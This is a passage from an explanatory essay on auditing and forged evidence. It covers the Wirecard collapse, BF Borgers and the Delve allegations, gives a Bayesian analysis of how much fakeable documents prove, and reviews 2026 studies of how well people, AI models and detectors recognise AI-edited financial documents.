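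An AI reviewer that sorted evidence by type would probably have labelled the March letters as confirmations received directly from an independent third party. That label is accurate but incomplete. To notice the gap, the reviewer would have had to consider who else must hold a record if the letters were true, and comparing the documents with one another does not raise that question.

### The move to Manila

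In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal Wirecard documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit, separate from EY's annual one. Around the end of the year, Wirecard said that it had replaced Citadelle with a new trustee, a lawyer in Manila, and that the escrow money was now in two large Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). By then the supposed balance was €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

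The evidence for the Philippine accounts included certificates that appeared to come from the two banks that supposedly held the money. To a reviewer who saw only the file, these would have looked like better evidence than a trustee's word, which EY had relied on before.

BDO and BPI both said in June 2020 that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. BDO told the Philippine central bank that one of its own marketing officers appeared to have fabricated a certificate. BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the documents. The central bank's governor said none of the missing money appeared to have entered the country's financial system. The new trustee denied wrongdoing and said he was a victim.

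If the banks' account is right, the certificates came from individual employees inside honest institutions. They stopped working once the question reached people at the banks who had no part in making them. Citadelle's letters had worked for years, partly because EY apparently had nobody else at Citadelle to ask.

### The special audit and the collapse

KPMG investigated whether the partner business had been real in 2016, 2017 and 2018. In its report, which Wirecard published on 28 April 2020, KPMG said it could not determine whether the reported revenue existed. It also found the evidence inadequate for about €1 billion of payments supposedly made into the escrow accounts, because it lacked bank records of the money arriving.

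Prosecutors allege that Wirecard's managers tried to deceive KPMG too, using documents forged for the special audit. Bellenhaus has confirmed the prosecution's account in all essential points, according to *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht*, an Ostfriesen-Zeitung article with dpa reporting. The judges have also shown the defendants many documents from the fraud, including sham contracts and forged account balances.

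KPMG faced much the same network of cooperating parties as EY had. It did not uncover the fraud either, but it declined to treat the trustee's papers as proof, so it did not give Wirecard the clean result the company wanted. Wirecard still told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts, which was misleading because KPMG had been unable to obtain the records that would have settled the question.

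Before deciding whether to approve the 2019 accounts, EY reportedly asked Wirecard to transfer several hundred million euros from the escrow accounts to Germany as a test, and the money never arrived. A test like this is harder to fake than any letter, because a trustee or bank employee who is willing to lie about €1.9 billion cannot transfer money that isn't there.

After the two banks disowned the documents, Wirecard announced on 18 June 2020 that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. Four days later the company said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. The reports on the Munich trial put the missing sum at €1.7 billion. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has found no trace of the money.

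### EY's defence

EY said in June 2020 that there were clear signs of an "elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving parties in several countries and institutions. It added that fraudsters who collude often put extensive effort into creating a false trail of documents, and that even extended audit procedures may not uncover such fraud.

In March 2016, a trustee answered EY's question directly and lied, so rules about who sends the confirmation letter would not have helped. Auditing standards also accept that collusion can defeat a properly conducted audit.

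Collusion is a weaker defence for EY's failure to check with OCBC, the bank where the trustee, Citadelle, supposedly held the money. Nobody has shown that OCBC was part of the fraud, and EY could have asked it during any of three annual audits. In 2020, the inquiry went past the trustee to the Philippine banks' own records and found fairly quickly that it could not confirm the money existed. Citadelle's collusion does not explain why EY treated its false letters as sufficient evidence.

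Martin Wambach, an auditor whom a German parliamentary committee appointed to examine EY's work, concluded in 2021 that the firm had missed warning signs of fraud and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on important points. In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed ones, and fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. In these findings, Wambach and APAS faulted the quality of the audits but did not accuse EY of joining in the fraud.

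### The courts at the end of 2026

A Singapore court convicted Shanmugaratnam and O'Sullivan in September 2025 after a 26-day trial. On 6 January 2026, it sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in jail and O'Sullivan to six and a half. O'Sullivan's lawyer had asked for a heavy fine or 16 weeks in jail, arguing that there was no evidence his client had benefited (Singapore Law Watch's *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years jail for Sporean*). Both men said they would appeal, and three further charges were still pending.

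The trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other former managers began in Munich in December 2022. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that on 3 December 2026, the trial's 298th day, the presiding judge and the defence discussed a timetable that would lead to a verdict on 14 January 2027. Prosecutors were due to make their closing speech on 10 December. The verdict could still be delayed, partly because Braun wants a full day for his final statement.

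Braun says the partner business was real, and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others stole its profits without his knowledge. The presiding judge called this speculation in September and said extensive investigation had found no sign of the business or of the alleged theft (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*). No known document proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt. The chat messages from his phone are missing, and dozens of witnesses abroad could not be found, refused to testify or did not reply. Marsalek disappeared in 2020 and is still a fugitive.

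| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors | Proved at trial; he said he would appeal |
| O'Sullivan instigated five of them | Proved at trial; he said he would appeal |
| Thilagaratnam signed letters to Wirecard without proper care | Admitted in a guilty plea |
| Wirecard's figures were invented | Admitted by Bellenhaus; Braun accepts that there was fraud but says the partner business was real |
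| Braun took part | Alleged; he denies it |
| The former chief accountant took part | Alleged; he denies it |
| Employees at two Philippine banks helped make false documents | BDO's account for one employee; suspected at BPI |
| EY breached its duties in the 2016–2018 audits | Found by APAS |

### When the reviewer colludes

A reviewed party that controls the reviewer does not need convincing forgeries, because nobody will examine them closely. The deception instead misleads people who rely on the reviewer's signature, such as investors, lenders and customers. Prosecutors accused auditors of taking part in such deception in the Parmalat and Satyam cases, which also involved false bank confirmations.

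False audit records can come from a real audit firm, in which case nobody has to fake their source. In May 2024, the SEC found that the US firm BF Borgers had failed to follow auditing standards in work that clients used in more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new, including records of planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner settled for a total of $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

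The SEC also found that BF Borgers had misled its clients about the quality of its work. Some of those clients may have had honest accounts and believed they were paying for a real audit. A review can therefore be false even when the company under review has done nothing wrong. The signature on a false review gives no reason to think the accounts are right, though they may be.

Reviewers have a commercial motive to go along with the deception. The reviewed party usually chooses and pays them, and a client that mainly needs the certificate is drawn to a cheap, quick review that never finds a problem. The pressure may be greater when a small audit firm gets most of its customers from one intermediary, since losing that intermediary would cost the firm far more than losing any one client.

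### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a US start-up, sells software that uses AI to help companies through compliance reviews, including SOC 2. Such a review normally takes months, partly because employees must gather records showing that the company follows its own security rules. Delve advertised that it could cut the time to days. In 2025 it raised $32 million at a valuation of about $300 million.

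In March 2026, an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of selling "fake compliance". DeepDelver, who claimed to have worked at a former Delve customer, alleged that Delve gave customers fabricated records of events that had not happened, such as board meetings and security tests, and that it wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. Willing audit firms then allegedly signed the reports.

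The main evidence was a set of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. According to DeepDelver, 493 of them were nearly identical, including their grammatical mistakes, and differed only in details such as the customer's name and logo.

Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not issue compliance reports and that only independent, licensed auditors write the final reports and opinions. It added that customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network. It described the allegedly fabricated evidence as templates that help customers document their processes, and said that other compliance companies offer them too.

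The point about templates reasonably answers part of the accusation. A security policy describes what a company intends to do, and hundreds of small software companies could honestly adopt the same one. But board minutes record a past event. If a customer accepts ready-made minutes for a meeting that never took place, those minutes are false evidence, whatever they are called in the software. Delve's general denial does not settle whether its customers did this or whether Delve encouraged them.

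Likewise, independent auditors' signatures on the reports do not establish that the auditors tested anything. Similar wording across the reports is weak evidence against the auditors, since audit firms reuse standard text and many of the customers were probably similar companies using the same software. The test results would be stronger evidence. If one honest review in ten found at least one failed control, the chance of 50 independent honest reviews finding none would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That chance would be higher if customers fixed their problems beforehand, so a long run of perfect results would justify examining the auditors' working papers but would not prove that the tests were invented.

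Later events hurt Delve's business but did not establish whether the allegations against it were true. In March, TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM, an open-source AI project that had obtained security certifications through Delve, had suffered a malware attack. LiteLLM then said it would repeat its certification with a different provider. A genuine review might not have prevented the attack, because a SOC 2 report does not guarantee that a company's software is safe. In April, Delve and Y Combinator, an early investor in the company, parted ways. Neither event is an official finding, and the allegations against both Delve and the audit firms rest on an anonymous accuser's account and leaked files.

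A customer deciding whether to trust a supplier would normally have seen only one of the 494 reports. That report would have had an accounting firm's signature, a description of the supplier's systems, and a list of tests with their results. An AI reviewer could have checked that every required section was there and that the conclusions followed from the results, and the report could have passed. The reviewer would have needed at least one other report to see the similarity that DeepDelver described, and evidence from outside the report to learn whether the auditor had done the tests.

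## How much a document proves when it can be faked

A forged bank statement can look exactly like a genuine one, so the more easily a dishonest company could have produced a statement, the less it should reassure a reviewer. Basic probability theory can be used to quantify this, and it also explains why a large file of documents can be hardly stronger evidence than a small one. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

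### The likelihood ratio

Suppose the auditor starts out believing there is a 5% chance that the £10 million is fraudulent. The odds that the money is real are then 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Derks, de Swart and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, argue that auditors should update such odds with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

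The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If an honest company always produces the evidence, and a dishonest one gets a fake past the reviewer with probability *f*, the ratio is 1/*f*.

Almost anyone can edit a PDF bank statement, so let *f* be 0.9. The ratio is then 1.11, which raises the odds against fraud from 19 to about 21 and lowers the chance of fraud from 5% to 4.5%. For a well-controlled confirmation, let *f* be 0.1. The ratio is then 10, which raises the odds from 19 to 190 and lowers the chance of fraud to 0.5%. Derks and colleagues use a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys that counts ratios between 1 and 3 as "anecdotal" evidence and ratios from 10 to 30 as strong. On that scale, the PDF is anecdotal evidence and the confirmation is at the bottom of the strong range.

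Honest companies can't always produce the evidence, because banks and customers sometimes ignore letters. If the auditor gets a reply for only 60% of honest companies, the ratio for a confirmation drops from 10 to 6. A missing reply then raises the chance of fraud from 5% to about 11%, because dishonest companies fail to produce one 90% of the time and honest companies 40% of the time. If the auditor gives up and accepts the PDF instead, the chance falls only to just under 10%, nearly twice the starting figure.

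### Why volume misleads

Suppose the auditor collects three pieces of evidence, each with *f* = 0.1. If a dishonest company has to succeed separately with each one, it gets all three through with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, and the chance of fraud falls to about 0.005%. But if a forger who can fake the first can fake the other two by the same means, that probability is still 0.1, and the chance of fraud stays at 0.5%. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that each piece had to be faked separately understates the risk about a hundredfold. The HPS invoices, contracts and customer emails allegedly all came from a single source.

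Derks and colleagues' main example relies on an independence assumption that is easy to miss. An auditor wants to know whether more than 3% of a company's purchase orders have an incorrect signature, examines 99, and finds nothing wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 31, which is very strong evidence that the error rate is 3% or less. The calculation treats the orders as independent observations and assumes that the auditor can recognise an incorrect signature. Those assumptions are reasonable for scattered clerical mistakes. But if one person had competently forged the whole batch, the auditor would also find nothing wrong. The likelihood ratio against that possibility is only 1/*f*, however many orders the auditor examines.

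*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more evidence can reduce confidence. It considers police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It assumes that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. The first few witnesses who agree make guilt more likely. After that, further agreement lowers the probability of guilt, because some witnesses at a fair line-up would have disagreed, so a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

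A single bank balance does not behave like this, since honest records of it should all agree, and extra copies simply add nothing. Customer confirmations are closer to the line-up. If one honest reply in ten raises some dispute or mistake, an honest company would get 30 spotless replies only about 4% of the time. A forger who writes all 30, and succeeds with probability 0.1, produces a spotless set more often than that. In this example the 30 perfect replies raise the chance of fraud from 5% to about 11%. (A forger who had thought about this would put in a few harmless disputes.)

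One remedy is to record which pieces of evidence could share a cause before counting them. In *The Belief-Function Approach to Aggregating Audit Evidence*, Srivastava represents evidence as a network, which allows for dependence between items. A simpler method would be for an AI reviewer to use provenance, the record of where each item came from and how it arrived, to group everything that one person could have faked and count each group as one piece of evidence.

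### Interception and collusion

For a confirmation, *f* combines two ways of cheating. Let *i* be the probability that a dishonest company intercepts the request and answers it in the bank's name. Let *c* be the probability that someone at the bank colludes if the request does get there. The reviewer learns the truth only if both fail, so

*f* = 1 − (1 − *i*)(1 − *c*)

With *i* = 0.08 and *c* = 0.02, *f* is 0.098, close to the 0.1 used for the confirmation earlier. Perfect control of the channel would reduce *i* to zero and *f* to 0.02. The chance of fraud after a clean reply would then be about 0.1%. For Wirecard's 2015 balances, the trustee itself was lying, so *c* was effectively 1 and a secure channel could not help.

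| Evidence accepted | *f* | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% |
| PDF statement | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| Confirmation | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Confirmation, perfect channel | 0.02 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Three items at 0.1, faked together | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Three items at 0.1, independent | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.005% |

The formula also shows how much a second confirmation helps. Suppose the money is split between two banks and the auditor takes both addresses from the company's own papers. A company that can intercept one request can probably intercept the other, so *f* for the pair falls only from 0.098 to about 0.080. If the auditor finds each address separately, the company has to defeat two unconnected channels, and *f* falls to about 0.01.

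A fraud can also survive if the true answer arrives and the reviewer disregards it, as the examiners at Peregrine did in 2011. If that happened 5% of the time, *f* would rise from about 0.10 to 0.14.

### The audit risk model

Auditors already have a standard way of reasoning about what they might miss. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides the risk into parts. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to misstatement before considering the company's own checks. Control risk is the risk that those checks fail to prevent or catch a misstatement, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it as well. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, multiplies them:

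AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Here AR is audit risk, IR is inherent risk, and CR is control risk. The appendix splits detection risk into AP, the risk that broad comparisons (such as this year's sales against last year's) miss the misstatement, and TD, the risk that detailed tests of individual items miss it. In one of its examples, the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 1, and judges control risk to be 0.5 and AP to be 0.3. Because the other defences seem decent, TD can be as high as 0.33, a one-in-three chance that the detailed tests miss the misstatement.

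The multiplication gives the chance that a misstatement exists and goes undetected, whereas Bayes' rule gives the chance that one exists once the tests have come back clean. Woodhead (1992), in *Audit Risk Modelling*, described the first approach as the American and British one and the second as Canadian. For the PDF statement, the two formulas give 4.50% and 4.52%, so the choice hardly matters here.

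The inputs matter much more. The appendix describes the component risks as independent, although the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) warned that the model does not work properly unless auditors assess them in relation to each other. Suppose a finance director forges the bank statement. The company's main check on cash is to compare its ledger with that statement. The finance director can make the two match and adjust the other figures until the broad comparisons look normal. CR and AP are then both close to 1, and TD is 0.9, the value for a forged PDF. If there is a fraud, the audit misses it about 90% of the time, while the auditor's working papers show a risk of 5%.

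The appendix also assumes that the audit firm's quality controls make "nonsampling risk" negligible. This is the risk of going wrong for reasons other than having looked at only a sample. But the main text of the same standard, in the version in force until 15 December 2026, notes that an auditor may fail to recognise misstatements in the documents examined, which would make the procedure ineffective even if it covered every item. An AI reviewer that reads every invoice eliminates sampling risk, which the appendix's model handles well, but the risk from forgery is almost entirely nonsampling risk.

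The PCAOB says the model is not meant to be a complete formula, and its definitions of inherent and control risk explicitly cover fraud. An auditor could enter realistic estimates of the risks a forger poses and get a sensible answer. But this takes deliberate effort, and the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* cautions auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking fraud.

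### When an opponent chooses the evidence

Even with better inputs, the model treats each risk as a fixed number. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019), in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, explain that this suits errors but not fraud, because a bookkeeper who types an extra zero would do so however the auditor worked, while someone planning a fraud takes the audit into account. Research going back to a 1985 paper by Fellingham and Newman therefore treats auditing as a game in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

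*The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2018) models an auditor who puts in effort *x* and misses fraud with probability e⁻ˣ, which corresponds to *f*. After a clean audit, the auditor updates the chance of dishonesty just as in the bank statement example. Unlike in that example, a dishonest manager also chooses how much to steal, weighing the gain if the auditor misses the fraud against a penalty that grows with the square of the amount. The best amount for the manager is proportional to *f*/(1 − *f*). Raising *f* from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the fraud nine times as likely to go undetected and the amount stolen 81 times as large. The figure of 81 depends on the assumed penalty, but it seems right that reviewers who accept weak evidence should expect bigger frauds as well as more undetected ones.

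A dishonest company can also cheat in the accounts that auditors consider safe, since auditors normally concentrate on the risky ones. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* found that auditors in an experimental audit game did not allow for this on their own. When prompted to think about what managers expected and how they might respond, the auditors did extra work, nearly all of it on "low-risk" accounts. The FRC's hypothetical contract tool has the same weakness if it passes only high-scoring contracts to a person, because a forger can leave out the clauses that raise the score.

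A company can also deceive an auditor through timing. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a compliance measure over 12 rounds, some of which the auditor checks. If the company knows which rounds will be checked, it can report truthfully in those and exaggerate in the rest. It then passes the checks just as an honest company would, so a clean check has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worthless as evidence. Keeping a random schedule private removed this advantage. Another simulated company cut the sample behind its report from 1,000 cases to 100 whenever results were poor. With the smaller sample, the auditor can allow about three times as much random variation, which can be enough to hide a false improvement of five percentage points. Because the simulated companies followed fixed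 scripts, the results show that these tactics can work, but not how often real companies use them.

The same reasoning applies to the formula for confirmations. Securing the channel lowers *f* from 0.098 to 0.02 only if *c* stays the same. Some companies that would have intercepted a letter may look for an accomplice at the bank instead. If that raised *c* to 0.05, *f* would fall only to 0.05, losing nearly 40% of the expected improvement. Peregrine is mild evidence that the switch is difficult. When electronic confirmation bypassed Wasendorf's post office box, he had no accomplice at US Bank, and the fraud ended within weeks.

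The practical danger for an AI reviewer is a threshold set from past cases. *Configuration of Detection Software* compares two ways of tuning fraud-detection systems, one that assumes fraudsters behave the same whatever the settings are and one that assumes they adapt. If a system is tuned on last year's forgeries, its *f* applies to last year's forgers and may be much higher for someone who can test many documents on the same system before submitting one.

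### What would estimate *f*

Known frauds are a poor basis for estimating *f*. Peregrine and Satyam show that false confirmations can succeed for years, but estimating *f* also requires data on failed attempts, and reviewers who reject an odd-looking letter rarely publish that they did.

Staged tests would be better. An audit firm could have testers submit forged evidence in mock audits and count how much its reviewers accept. To be 95% confident that *f* is below 0.02, it would need about 150 attempts with no forgery accepted. The attempts would also have to differ, because 150 uses of one trick are closer to one test than to 150. The average could still mislead. If one method in 50 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 2%, but a forger who finds that method succeeds every time.

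Auditors could measure interception on real audits by resending a random sample of past confirmation requests to contacts they find independently. If 5% of companies are fraudulent and 8% of those intercept their confirmations, only about four in every thousand repeated requests would expose a false reply, so a useful estimate would require many thousands of requests. Collusion is harder to measure because a dishonest bank employee would probably give the same answer twice. The auditor would have to compare the reply with something the employee does not control, such as the bank's own ledger or a test withdrawal.

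The 5% starting figure needs evidence too. Fukukawa, Mock and Srivastava (2014), in *Assessing the Risk of Fraud at Olympus*, reconstructed the 1999 audit of the Japanese camera maker, which was hiding investment losses. They assumed a starting "plausibility" of fraud of 0.05 because the previous year's audit was clean. Their method, belief functions, lets the auditor leave part of the judgement unassigned. A weak warning sign might put 10% of the weight on fraud, nothing on honesty, and 90% on "don't know". They also assessed the making of fictitious documents as a separate step. They concluded that the method would probably have alerted the auditors to fraud, but they chose the strength of each warning sign after the fraud was public knowledge, so the reconstruction is weak evidence of how well an auditor could have judged those strengths in 1999.

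## Can a forgery be recognised from the file itself?

A reviewer who could recognise forgeries by inspecting the file would lower *f*, the chance that a dishonest company's fake gets through, without contacting anyone. This would be especially useful to AI reviewers, who often have only the file. Researchers tested this many times in 2026. People and general AI models did best when a forgery contradicted itself, and specialised detection software did best on the kinds of forgery it was trained on.

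### What a checker can examine

A checker can examine how the bank statement for £10 million looks, how its file is built, and whether its contents agree with each other, with the company's other papers, and with public facts.

Editing an image can leave visual traces. A pasted digit may have sharper edges than its neighbours, or the patch around it may show different signs of compression. Detection programs look for such differences pixel by pixel. TruFor, a leading general-purpose detector, looks for breaks in the faint noise pattern that a camera leaves across a photograph. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIForge-Doc* that such programs are weaker against AI editing tools, which generate pixels whose noise closely matches the surroundings. A statement downloaded as a PDF has no camera noise to check.

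The file also holds information that the page does not show, such as the program that produced a PDF and its internal bookmarks. Images can carry a label recording that an AI system made them. OpenAI attaches one to every GPT-4o image, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*, but a checker needs a special tool to see it, and some users may be able to remove it. The label is therefore good evidence that an AI made the image, while its absence is evidence of very little. An odd file structure is ambiguous too, because honest people scan, merge and re-save their documents. (A valid digital signature from the bank would be much stronger evidence.)

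Checks for consistency and against outside facts both test what a document states. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write such checks as short programs for a system that examines scanned passports, birth certificates and driving licences. One existing check in that system compares a document's number and issue date with those of all other documents of its type, since numbers often rise over time. Another tests whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country.

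Consistency checks miss forgeries whose details all agree, and someone who writes the whole file can make the details agree. Public facts rarely help to check the claim that matters most, because no directory lists the company's bank balance. Genuine documents also sometimes fail these checks. Schmidberger and colleagues treat a warning as a reason for an expert to look more closely, not as proof of forgery.

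### Three loan reviewers and 134 altered PDFs

In October 2026, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a small study, tested what experienced people notice in an ordinary first review. It started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar PDFs, all belonging to the first author. AI agents replaced the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, but left every amount, date and balance unchanged. This produced 134 altered PDFs in three packages.

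Three freelancers with experience as underwriters or loan processors reviewed one package each. The researchers asked them to report any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but didn't tell them that the files were forgeries. One reviewer left out two files, so they returned 132 judgements in total. The researchers then compared each concern with the original document and gave credit only when a reviewer had noticed something that the editing had changed.

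Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) contained such a concern. All 14 involved identifying numbers that did not match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of one statement or a taxpayer number that differed between two forms, and none was based on how an edit looked. In seven of the 14, the reviewer also complained that transactions looked cropped or edited, or that the background looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same layout and shading. The reviewer suspected three other files only because of genuine features, such as tax amounts below one dollar.

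The researchers knew that the editing had left mismatched numbers in most of the files, and they kept them in. How often reviewers noticed depended on where the mismatch was:

| Mismatch in identifying numbers | Judgements | With a concern traceable to an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Software can easily compare every number across 45 files, which is tedious for a person, so automating this check is probably the cheapest improvement a lender could make. It would also raise false alarms, because honest applicants move house and have several accounts. Ren and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms there would be.

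With only three reviewers, 10.6% is not a reliable estimate for underwriters in general. The packages included no genuine files, so it is unclear how often these reviewers would have raised similar doubts about honest applicants. The reviewers were paid $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, or roughly one to four minutes per file. A lender's own staff might take more care, and could phone the employer or the bank. After reporting a labelling mistake, one reviewer changed 18 judgements from "suspicious" to "clear", more than the 15 "suspicious" judgements that remained across all three reviewers.

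The study came from Scam AI, which develops software for detecting forged documents, and evidence that people miss forgeries helps sell such software. But the design made these forgeries fairly easy to catch by comparing numbers, so the count was not low simply because the test was impossible.

### AI-made receipts

A simpler flaw in early AI-made receipts was that the numbers often did not add up. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combined 300 genuine receipts with 935 made using OpenAI's GPT-4o and its image generator. Five general AI models examined each receipt's appearance, arithmetic and details such as the shop's address, then decided whether an AI had made it. Thirty people rated the receipts' realism from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or lower as recognising a fake.

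| Checker | AI-made receipts caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

Grok 4 caught nearly all the AI-made receipts only because it flagged nearly every receipt. The two best models, Claude and Gemini, seem to have relied heavily on arithmetic. Claude reported a wrong sum in 97.2% of the AI-made receipts and Gemini in 85.9%, though these errors were not independently verified.

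People were better than any of the models at telling AI-made receipts from genuine ones by appearance. Their average ratings for the two groups differed by 1.87 points, compared with 1.38 for Claude. But they were asked to judge appearance, not to add up the items, and they typically spent 14 seconds on each receipt, so the results are weak evidence about how an expense clerk with a calculator would compare with Claude.

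Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the models would do without clues from the arithmetic, by discarding alarms based on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score, which balances missed forgeries against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. But three quarters of the receipts in the test were AI-made, so even answering "AI" every time would score 0.862. The genuine receipts also came from separate collections and were in a different image format, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

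Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic clue will probably fade as image generators improve. Newer fakes already seem more convincing. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test with more than 3,000 receipts and forms that researchers altered using OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time. Ren and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that test, say participants compared forgeries with their originals, so guessing would score about 50%.

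One practitioner in ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (November 2025) was more relaxed: "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." This offers some reassurance about crude fakes, but a practitioner who had been fooled by a receipt would not have known it was AI-generated.

The number of people who submit AI-made receipts is harder to establish. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, found that such receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, up from none a year earlier. AppZen gains customers if companies worry about this kind of fraud, and its figure includes only detected forgeries. The 2026 figures above, all from research involving Scam AI, measure how well people and models recognise AI-made receipts, not how common the receipts are.

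### One altered number

An AI has far fewer chances to make a mistake when it changes one number on a receipt than when it generates the whole receipt. Wu and colleagues, who also included a Scam AI researcher, built a set of 4,061 genuine receipts and forms, each with one field altered by an AI tool. The altered area was typically less than 1% of the image. They tested three checkers on 812 of the forgeries and the 812 matching originals.

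Each checker's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine document. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. TruFor scored 0.751, compared with the 0.96 its developers reported on a standard set of manipulated photographs. DocTamper, a detector trained on documents, scored 0.563, compared with 0.98 on the kind of forgery it was trained to detect. GPT-4o, a general AI model, scored 0.509, which is not significantly better than guessing.

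GPT-4o often had little evidence to reason from. About a third of the edits changed a telephone number or a number in a shop's address, which nothing else on a receipt would normally contradict. A directory might have exposed the change, but GPT-4o saw only the image. The researchers tested a version from November 2024, so stronger models may now do better on the same files.

TruFor's lower score could mean that AI edits are harder to detect than older kinds of edit, that edits are harder to detect in documents than in photographs of other things, or both. Wu and colleagues could not separate these explanations. A controlled comparison in *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that documents are part of the reason for the lower score.

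Researchers ran 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects through the same image generators. They then set each of six detectors to wrongly flag 5% of genuine images. The best detector caught 72.7% of the AI-made images of other subjects but only 59.4% of the AI-made documents. One reason seems to be that blank paper gives a detector little evidence. The same detector caught 44.6% of fakes when it examined areas without text and 63.1% when it examined areas dense with text.

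### Detectors on unfamiliar documents

A lender that buys a detector will rarely have many known forgeries to adjust it with. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), another study co-written by a Scam AI researcher, reproduced this situation. It ran 14 published detectors, exactly as released, on eight sets of forged documents, including receipts, identity cards and scanned pages.

None of the 14 detectors worked reliably across the different kinds of document, often because the cutoff for marking a pixel as altered was too high. The detectors score each pixel from 0 to 1 and normally mark it as altered if the score is above 0.5. In the photographs used to develop many of them, forgers had altered 10–30% of the image. In the document sets, the share was between 0.27% and 4.17%, and the scores were generally much lower. Many detectors still ranked altered pixels above genuine ones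 fairly well, but almost none of the altered pixels reached 0.5.

In representative cases, Zhao and colleagues recovered 39–55% of the accuracy lost to the bad cut-off by choosing a new one using ten sample images of the kind being checked. This is encouraging for a lender that has ten confirmed forgeries of, say, one bank's statements. However, the main scores covered only forged images and measured how well detectors located the altered part, so the lender can't use them to estimate how many honest customers' statements the software would flag.

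Training a detector on documents can also help, though it takes far more data than adjusting a cut-off. Fu and colleagues also tested nine existing detectors on AI-made and AI-edited documents from 13 image-generation methods. Half of each test set was genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The best existing detector averaged 70.2%. The researchers' own detector, which concentrated on areas dense with text, averaged 79.1% after training on ordinary photographs and 85.3% after training on 46,000 images of documents.

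Even that detector did poorly on edited images of documents that were created as computer files rather than photographed, scoring 65.6% on edits by one image model and 50.0% on edits by another. Some existing detectors did worse than guessing, including one that scored 23.9%. Bank statements and payslips are now mostly created as computer files, so these are the documents for which lenders and auditors most need reliable detection.

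Qu (2026) argues in *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* that existing training datasets cover too few image types, languages and generators to produce a robust detector. If so, broader datasets would help, but new generators keep appearing, and a detector can only train on forgeries that already exist.

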